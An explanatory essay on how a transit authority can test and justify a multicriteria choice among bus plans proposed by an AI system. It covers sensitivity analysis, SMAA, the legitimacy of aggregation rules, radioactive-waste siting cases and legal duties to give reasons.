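When the authority averages the three groups' scores, Plan C beats Plan A by 59.7 points to 53.3. Before announcing C, the authority should run a sensitivity analysis to check how much each number behind this result could change before A took the lead. It must then give the people who preferred A or B a reason to accept C, which no calculation can provide.

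### How far each number can move

The group weights are the obvious thing to test first. For C to beat A, the residents without cars need a weight of about 22 per cent if the other two groups share the rest equally. The required weight falls to 3 per cent if the business association gets all the rest, and rises to 35 per cent if the budget office does.

The forecasts also need testing, because an AI system may have overestimated how well a plan would work. The table shows how far each of Plan C's value scores could fall before Plan A overtook it, with the scales and all other scores fixed.

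| Criterion | Plan C's score | Plan A leads if C scores below |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | 45 | 30.4 |
| Access without a car | 55 | 37.7 |
| Air quality | 100 | 68.3 |

An error of 15 points on a single criterion would be large. But one system made all the forecasts, so it may have erred in the same direction on several criteria. If it overrated C by 6.4 points on every criterion, A should have won.

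The groups' own weights are imprecise too. Suppose each group's cost weight could be off by up to 0.06 in either direction, with every error in that range equally likely and the access weight changing to offset it. An analyst could choose errors that make A win, but random errors would rarely do so. A wins in about 1 in 27,000 draws if the three errors are independent, and in about 1 in 50 if a flawed questionnaire produces the same error in all three groups.

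### The share of weights that supports each plan

Changing one number at a time misses the effect of changing several together. Stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis (SMAA) covers the whole range of possible weights. *Stochastic multiobjective acceptability analysis* (1998) introduced it for groups of decision makers who need not state their preferences. Software typically draws thousands of random sets of weights and finds which plan wins under each. A plan's acceptability index is the share of sets under which it wins. Its central weight vector is the average of the sets under which it wins, and describes a typical supporter of the plan. The software can also draw uncertain performance figures at random.

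The original index can favour extreme plans that few people support over good compromises. *SMAA-2* therefore also counts how often each plan comes second, third and so on. The following table shows how often each bus plan takes each rank when every possible set of criterion weights is equally likely.

| | First | Second | Third | Central weights (cost, access, air quality) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
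| Plan A | 26% | 40% | 33% | 0.66, 0.17, 0.17 |
| Plan B | 16% | 18% | 67% | 0.17, 0.73, 0.10 |
| Plan C | 58% | 42% | 0% | 0.23, 0.30, 0.47 |

Plan A's typical supporter resembles the budget office, and Plan B's resembles the residents. Plan C's typical supporter cares most about air quality, unlike any of the three groups. The 58 per cent is therefore a share of possible opinions, and an official who presented it as public support would mislead people.

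The authority can do the same with the group weights, keeping each group's criterion weights fixed. C then wins under 53 per cent of all possible group weights, A under 37 per cent and B under 10 per cent. If the authority requires every group to have a weight of at least 0.2, C wins under 87 per cent of the remaining weights, A under 13 per cent and B under none.

*Multiple criteria decision analysis with the SRF-II method to compare hypotheses* (2020), a study of new uses for a historic building, argues that many sets of weights usually fit what a decision maker has said, so recommending an option on the basis of just one is "arbitrary to some extent". This is a good reason to consider all of them, as SMAA does. But SMAA also needs a probability distribution over the weights, as *Inducing a probability distribution in Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis* (2023) explains, and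 somebody has to choose it. The minimum of 0.2 raised C's share from 53 to 87 per cent, so the authority would have to defend that minimum as it would defend a group weight.

IMI PROTECT's *SMAA (Stochastic Multi-attribute Acceptability Analysis)* describes trials of the method in three case studies of medicines' benefits and risks, including one on the blood thinner warfarin. It found the ranked probabilities simple to interpret, but producing them took more mathematical and computing knowledge.

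### A guarantee against changed reports

Another approach is to prove in advance how much damage mistaken or dishonest reports could do. *Beyond Predictions* (Vineis, Perelli and Tolomei, 2025) describes a system that predicts how satisfied each stakeholder would be with each possible action. It tries several rules for combining these predictions, including averaging, the worst-off rule and Nash bargaining, and keeps the one that scores best on a weighted set of measures, such as accuracy, fairness and profit.

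Their robustness certificate covers a coalition of stakeholders who can each shift their reported satisfaction by at most δ, on a scale from 0 to 1. It gives a floor below which a rule's score cannot fall:

floor = smoothed score − δ × G − δ²β / (2τ²μ²) − κτ

A rule that picks one best action is hard to analyse because a slight change in a report can abruptly change its choice. The researchers therefore study a smoothed version that spreads its choice over several actions, more widely when τ is larger. G measures how sensitive the smoothed score is to the coalition's reports, and β limits how sharply that sensitivity can change. The number μ keeps satisfaction away from the ends of the scale. The last term accounts for the difference between the smoothed rule and the real one. Lowering τ reduces that difference but increases the term containing β, so they derive the value of τ that balances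 the two.

Nobody can yet use this to certify a real decision, because Vineis and colleagues leave finding values for β and κ to future work. They also say that the ranking of the rules should stay the same if the gaps between the rules' scores exceed the combined smoothing errors. This condition looks incomplete, because a smoothing error measures the difference between two versions of a rule on the same reports, not how far new reports would move the score. Their experiments, on loans and infant health care, used invented stakeholder preferences and did not test the certificate.

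For the bus plans, the authority can calculate an exact guarantee by hand. The table shows the smallest error in each plan's total, in points, that could make another plan tie with the winner.

| Rule | Winner | If one group's totals are wrong | If all three groups' totals are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | C | 9.5 | 3.2 |
| Lowest score with any group | C | 21.75 | 21 |
| Majority vote | A | 0.75 | 0.75 |

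The majority result is fragile because the association prefers A to C by only 1.5 points. Moving 0.75 points from A to C would make the association indifferent between them.

### When several methods disagree

An authority can also run several methods on the same data. In *A comparison of multiple criteria analysis techniques for water resource management*, Hajkowicz and Higgins (2008) applied five methods to six published decisions, including irrigation in India and projects on the Danube, keeping the weights and performance figures fixed. All five methods put the same option first in every case, and in three cases the full rankings also matched almost perfectly.

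That is weaker evidence than it seems, because some of the methods were nearly the same. One was the proportional version of PROMETHEE II, which is equivalent to the additive formula. Compromise programming, which measures each option's distance from an ideal, also reduces to the additive formula at one setting, and its rankings matched the formula's in all six cases. The other two methods were a better test. One used only the order of the criteria, and the other, Evamix, treated rankings and measurements separately. These two also chose the same winners, but in a decision about an Iranian city's water supply, the correlation between their full rankings was only 0.29.

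*Rank disagreement* (1995) reports similar results from experiments. Additive scoring and AHP very often ranked the same option first when applied to the same data, while TOPSIS and two other methods agreed with additive scoring less often.

In other comparisons, the winner depended on the method. Wang and Rangaiah (2025), in *Multi-Criteria Decision-Making*, ran nine methods on an illustrative table of five options and three criteria. Option 2 won under four methods, option 4 under another four, and option 1 under one. Option 4 is the best on one criterion and the worst on another, so its rank depends on how much the method lets the strength offset the weakness. One of the nine methods, in the version used, ignored the criterion weights. A companion chapter, *Multi-Criteria Decision-Making* (2025), compared six methods on another table, and five gave the same winner.

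The way scores are rescaled can affect the ranking as much as the method used to combine them. Cabral and Schachner (2025), in *Addressing Methodological Sensitivity in MCDM with a Systematic Pipeline Approach*, built software that runs every combination of the chosen steps. They tested it on nine cryptocurrencies, with three ways of scaling the data and two ways of combining it. Binance Coin ranked first in both runs that stretched each criterion's scores to fill the range from 0 to 1, and Bitcoin ranked first in the other four. The bottom two currencies never changed, while Dogecoin ranked anywhere from fourth to seventh.

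In one example in *Are MCDA Methods Benchmarkable?*, the same option came first in 10 of 12 combinations of four methods and three sets of weights. Agreement also varies between problems. *Selected multi-criteria decision-making methods and their applications to product and system design* (2024) reports that five methods all chose the same machine tool under one set of weights. For a chemical recovery process, only two of the five agreed under a different set of weights.

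In *Multi-attribute decision making*, Zanakis, Solomon and colleagues (1998) simulated eight methods for ranking alternatives and found that the rankings differed more when there were many alternatives. An authority that asks an AI system for fifty bus plans should therefore expect its choice of method to matter more than if it had asked for three.

Myšiak (2006), in *Consistency of the Results of Different MCA Methods*, reviewed such experiments and found that many researchers recommend using at least two methods. This is a sensible way to find problems, but the authority should not choose a plan because most of the methods favour it. Three versions of the additive formula would count three times, just as a budget office listed three times would. It is more useful to find out why the methods disagree and discuss that with the groups, for example by asking whether the strength of their preferences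 should count.

A formal analysis can produce a ranking that differs far more from an official process's ranking than from another formula's. Norway's master plan for water resources had to rank 542 hydropower projects, and the official ranking came from a process that was open to investigation but not analytical. *Ranking Hydroelectric Power Projects with Multicriteria Decision Analysis* describes a review using MCDA that produced almost the reverse of the official ranking, to the researchers' embarrassment. After a public confrontation, the two sides worked together on combining their approaches.

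### A stable result from an unfair list

Hajkowicz and Higgins conclude that choosing the options, criteria and weights usually matters more than choosing the method. The same applies to choosing the groups. The two groups other than the residents both prefer Plan A to the other plans. If the authority leaves out the residents, A wins under every division of weight between those two groups, and under averaging, the worst-off rule and majority vote. An acceptability analysis would then give A 100 per cent.

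The unfair list of stakeholders produces a more stable result than the fair one because it leaves out the people whose disagreement the tests would detect. Omitting a criterion can have the same effect. For example, an authority that never measures access cannot discover that its result depends on it.

Sensitivity analysis can show which choices affect which plan wins. The authority can leave disagreements about the other choices unresolved, but it needs to justify the ones that affect the result with reasons that the people affected could recognise as reasons.

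### What the losers have reason to accept

A procedure is legitimate if people have reason to accept its results even when they preferred another plan. Political philosophers disagree about what gives people that reason.

One answer is that people should accept a fair procedure because it treats them as equals. This is the usual argument for majority voting. In 1952, Kenneth May proved that with two options, majority rule is the only rule that always gives a result or a tie, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and lets one voter's change of mind break a tie. But averaging with equal group weights and the worst-off-group rule also treat groups alike, since swapping two groups' names would not change the result. Voting by group also fails to treat people as equals when the groups differ greatly in size. If the same groups vote every year, the budget office and the association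 can outvote the residents each time.

Others judge a procedure by its outcomes. Someone who thinks a gain to one group can offset an equal loss to another will favour averaging, and someone who gives priority to whoever does worst will favour the worst-off-group rule. Majority vote, which selects Plan A, looks poor by either measure. But both measures rely on the groups' own scores, and a budget officer who thinks the city will go bankrupt under Plan C has a different idea of a good outcome. The authority could settle part of this dispute later by checking what the network cost and how many people lost a journey to work.

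Another view requires everyone affected to consent to the decision. This would give each group a veto, which favours whoever is happy with the present buses. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon proposed a weaker requirement, that nobody could reasonably reject the principle behind the decision. Applying it means comparing individuals' objections to each alternative. One rough measure of a group's objection to a plan is how far the plan falls short of the group's favourite.

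| | Budget office | Business association | Residents without cars | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 0 | 0 | 65 | 65 |
| Plan B | 70 | 45 | 0 | 70 |
| Plan C | 23 | 1.5 | 21.5 | 23 |

By this measure C is the easiest plan to justify. That supports choosing C, as both averaging and the worst-off-group rule do, but it doesn't necessarily support either rule. A group could inflate its objection by naming an extravagant favourite, so the authority would have to ask whether each objection is reasonable as well as how large it is.

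Norman Daniels, a philosopher, and James Sabin, a psychiatrist, developed a more practical standard for health insurers and public health systems that have to refuse some treatments. They doubted that people would agree on principles for rationing care, so they set conditions for the process, which they called accountability for reasonableness:

- **Relevance:** the decision rests on reasons that fair-minded people would accept as relevant.
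- **Publicity:** the decision and the reasons for it are public.
- **Appeal:** people can challenge the decision, and the decision makers revise it in the light of new evidence or arguments.
- **Enforcement:** somebody makes sure that the other conditions hold.

These conditions leave the choice of aggregation rule open, but they affect what the authority must explain. Under averaging, it must explain why it counts a point from one group the same as a point from another. Under the worst-off-group rule, it must explain why large gains to the other groups do not count. Under majority vote, it must explain why it ignores how strong preferences are.

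The conditions also make appeals easier under some rules than others. Under averaging, a resident who shows that Plan C's access score omits a night shift can ask the authority to correct the score and recalculate. In a majority vote, the same evidence matters only if it changes a group's ranking.

Critics can fairly object that the standard relies on "fair-minded" people without defining who they are. An authority could publish careful reasons, hear every appeal and still reject them all. The standard is more demanding when a body independent of the one that chose the plan hears the appeals.

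### Value judgements and elected bodies

Some people would object to the whole calculation because they see the value of access as a political judgement, to be made by people whom voters can remove. A council can weigh the bus network against schools and housing, honour an earlier promise, or change its mind when circumstances change. Danielson reports that some decision makers worry that MCDA gives too much influence to people nobody elected.

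In the British manual, the Department for Communities and Local Government partly agrees. It treats the final choice as a separate stage after the analysis, because no technique can include every judgement that matters, such as judgements about political effects or future changes in the world. Officials or ministers make that choice, depending on how political it is. But the department also tells analysts to address openly whose objectives the analysis represents.

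The usual reply is that choosing a plan implies weights even if no one states them, and the choice affects people in the same way. A council that chooses Plan A over Plan C acts as if the residents' weight were less than 22 per cent, given the three groups' scores and an equal split of the remaining weight between the other two groups. Danielson adds that explicit trade-offs can expose a politician who favours a project or an interest group for hidden reasons, which helps explain why some politicians avoid making their trade-offs explicit.

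This reply correctly describes the effect of the choice, but it is weaker evidence of the council's reasoning. The council may have chosen A because it distrusted the forecasts for C, or because C would break a contract, and neither reason implies that it gave the residents a low weight. Residents can therefore use the calculation to ask the council why it chose A, and the council should be able to answer. An elected council can also set the group weights itself or reject the recommended plan, as long as it says which judgement it is making. Leaving the weights at an AI system's default settings does not return the judgement to elected people.

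### Two decisions about radioactive waste

The US Department of Energy had to explain such a departure in 1986. The Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982 required it to nominate at least five sites for an underground store of radioactive waste and recommend three of them for detailed study. The department's *A Multiattribute Utility Analysis of Sites Nominated for Characterization for the First Radioactive-Waste Repository* compared the five nominated sites on health, environmental and social effects and cost. The department's recommendation, published at the same time, did not follow the resulting ranking.

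| Site | Rock | Rank in the analysis | Recommended for study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yucca Mountain, Nevada | tuff | 1 | yes |
| Richton Dome, Mississippi | salt | 2 | no |
| Deaf Smith County, Texas | salt | 3 | yes |
| Davis Canyon, Utah | salt | 4 | no |
| Hanford, Washington | basalt | 5 | yes |

Hanford came last for the periods both before and after the store closed, so changing the relative weights of the two periods could not have improved its rank. The department replied that the analysis was only an aid to its decision. It wanted to study different kinds of rock, so that a problem with one kind would not rule out every site.

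That reason is relevant because the three best individual sites may not be the best three to study together. Three salt sites, for example, could all fail from the same cause. But variety alone does not explain why the department preferred Deaf Smith County to Richton Dome, another salt site that ranked higher. The analysis scored sites individually, but the department was choosing a set of three, so the published ranking could not show whether the extra variety justified including Hanford. An analysis of possible sets would have tested the department's reason directly.

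States with selected sites challenged the department's choice in court, and in 1987 Congress told the department to study only Yucca Mountain. Because the department had published its method and figures, critics could see where its choice departed from them. Publishing them made the decision easier to contest and did not persuade the affected states to accept it.

Britain's Committee on Radioactive Waste Management combined MCDA with public deliberation from the start. The government set it up in 2003 to recommend what to do with the country's more dangerous radioactive waste. Its final report, *Managing our Radioactive Waste Safely* (2006), describes how specialists scored the shortlisted options and the committee's members weighted the criteria. The committee also consulted citizens' panels, stakeholder groups and schools, and tested whether different weights would change the result.

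Before making a recommendation, the members compared the options as a whole as well as by their totals, taking account of ethical arguments and what they had heard from the public. In both comparisons, burying the waste deep underground came out ahead of storing it indefinitely. The committee recommended deep disposal, with secure storage until a site was ready, and said communities should take part willingly. The government accepted the main recommendations later that year.

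The agreement between the two approaches is useful evidence, but the approaches were not independent, because the same members did both and knew the scores when they made the overall comparison. Some scientists thought the committee gave too much attention to public engagement and too little to scientific expertise. Two of its original members, Keith Baverstock and David Ball, left in 2005 and became public critics of its work.

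The committee had kept the choice of a disposal method separate from the choice of a site, and support for deep disposal did not settle where the site would be. In 2013, Cumbria County Council voted to withdraw from the search for a site, although two borough councils in the area wanted to continue. A transit authority may likewise find that people accept the principle behind Plan C but object when they see which stops would close.

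### What the decision record should contain

Both committees and critics need more than a final table to check a decision. When an AI system has proposed the plans, the record also has to show how the list of plans came about. Running the same prompt again may produce different plans, so the authority should save the output itself. A useful record would contain:

- the instructions given to the AI system, its name and version, and every plan it produced, with the reason for discarding each rejected plan
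- the groups the authority invited, the people it considered and left out, and how it chose each group's representatives
- the performance table in real units, the source of each forecast and its likely error, and the end points of each scale
- the questions put to each group, its original weights, any later changes and the reasons for them, without identifying individual residents
- the group weights, aggregation rule, vetoes and tie-break, with the date on which the authority fixed each one and who approved it
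- the results of the sensitivity tests, above all the ones that changed the winner
- the final decision, who made it, any departure from the analysis, and the objections that remained
- how to appeal, who hears appeals, and when the authority will compare the forecasts with what happened.

In addition to the long record, the authority should write a one-page explanation for the people who did not get their preferred plan. It could tell residents that Plan B would have given them better access, that it chose C because B was the most expensive plan and both other groups ranked B last, and that C still improves access considerably compared with A. It should also tell them that A would have won a majority vote of the groups and explain why it did not use one. Residents could then dispute the authority's actual reasons instead of guessing at them.

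### Legal duties to give reasons

Many laws on automated decisions give rights to individuals. In France, a public body that uses an algorithm to decide a person's case must generally tell them. On request, it must also explain how the algorithm contributed to the decision, which data it used, and which parameters and weights it applied to that person. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to a clear explanation of an AI system's role in certain decisions that seriously affect them, if the system is in a listed high-risk category. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the Act's main rules for high-risk systems, so a public body has to check which duties apply to it and when they start.

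The choice of a bus network would probably fall outside both laws, because it affects thousands of people without deciding any one person's case. Ordinary administrative law matters more. In the *State Farm* case of 1983, the US Supreme Court held that courts can set aside a federal agency's decision as arbitrary if the agency fails to explain a rational connection between the facts and its choice. A city's transit authority would answer mainly to state law, and its duties would depend on the state.

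English law has no general duty to give reasons, though statutes and the courts require them in many situations. It also sets standards for consultation. In *Moseley v Haringey* (2014), the UK Supreme Court found a London council's consultation on cutting council tax support for poorer households unlawful because the council had not explained the alternatives it had rejected, such as raising the tax or using its reserves. An authority that consults people on three of fifty proposed plans without mentioning the rest could face a similar challenge.

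British public bodies must also consider how their decisions affect groups protected by equality law, such as disabled and older people. In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had not done enough to find out whether its facial recognition software was biased. The supplier had kept details of the software confidential, but the court held that this did not relieve the police of their duty. A British transit authority would likewise have to check for itself which groups an AI system's plans would disadvantage.
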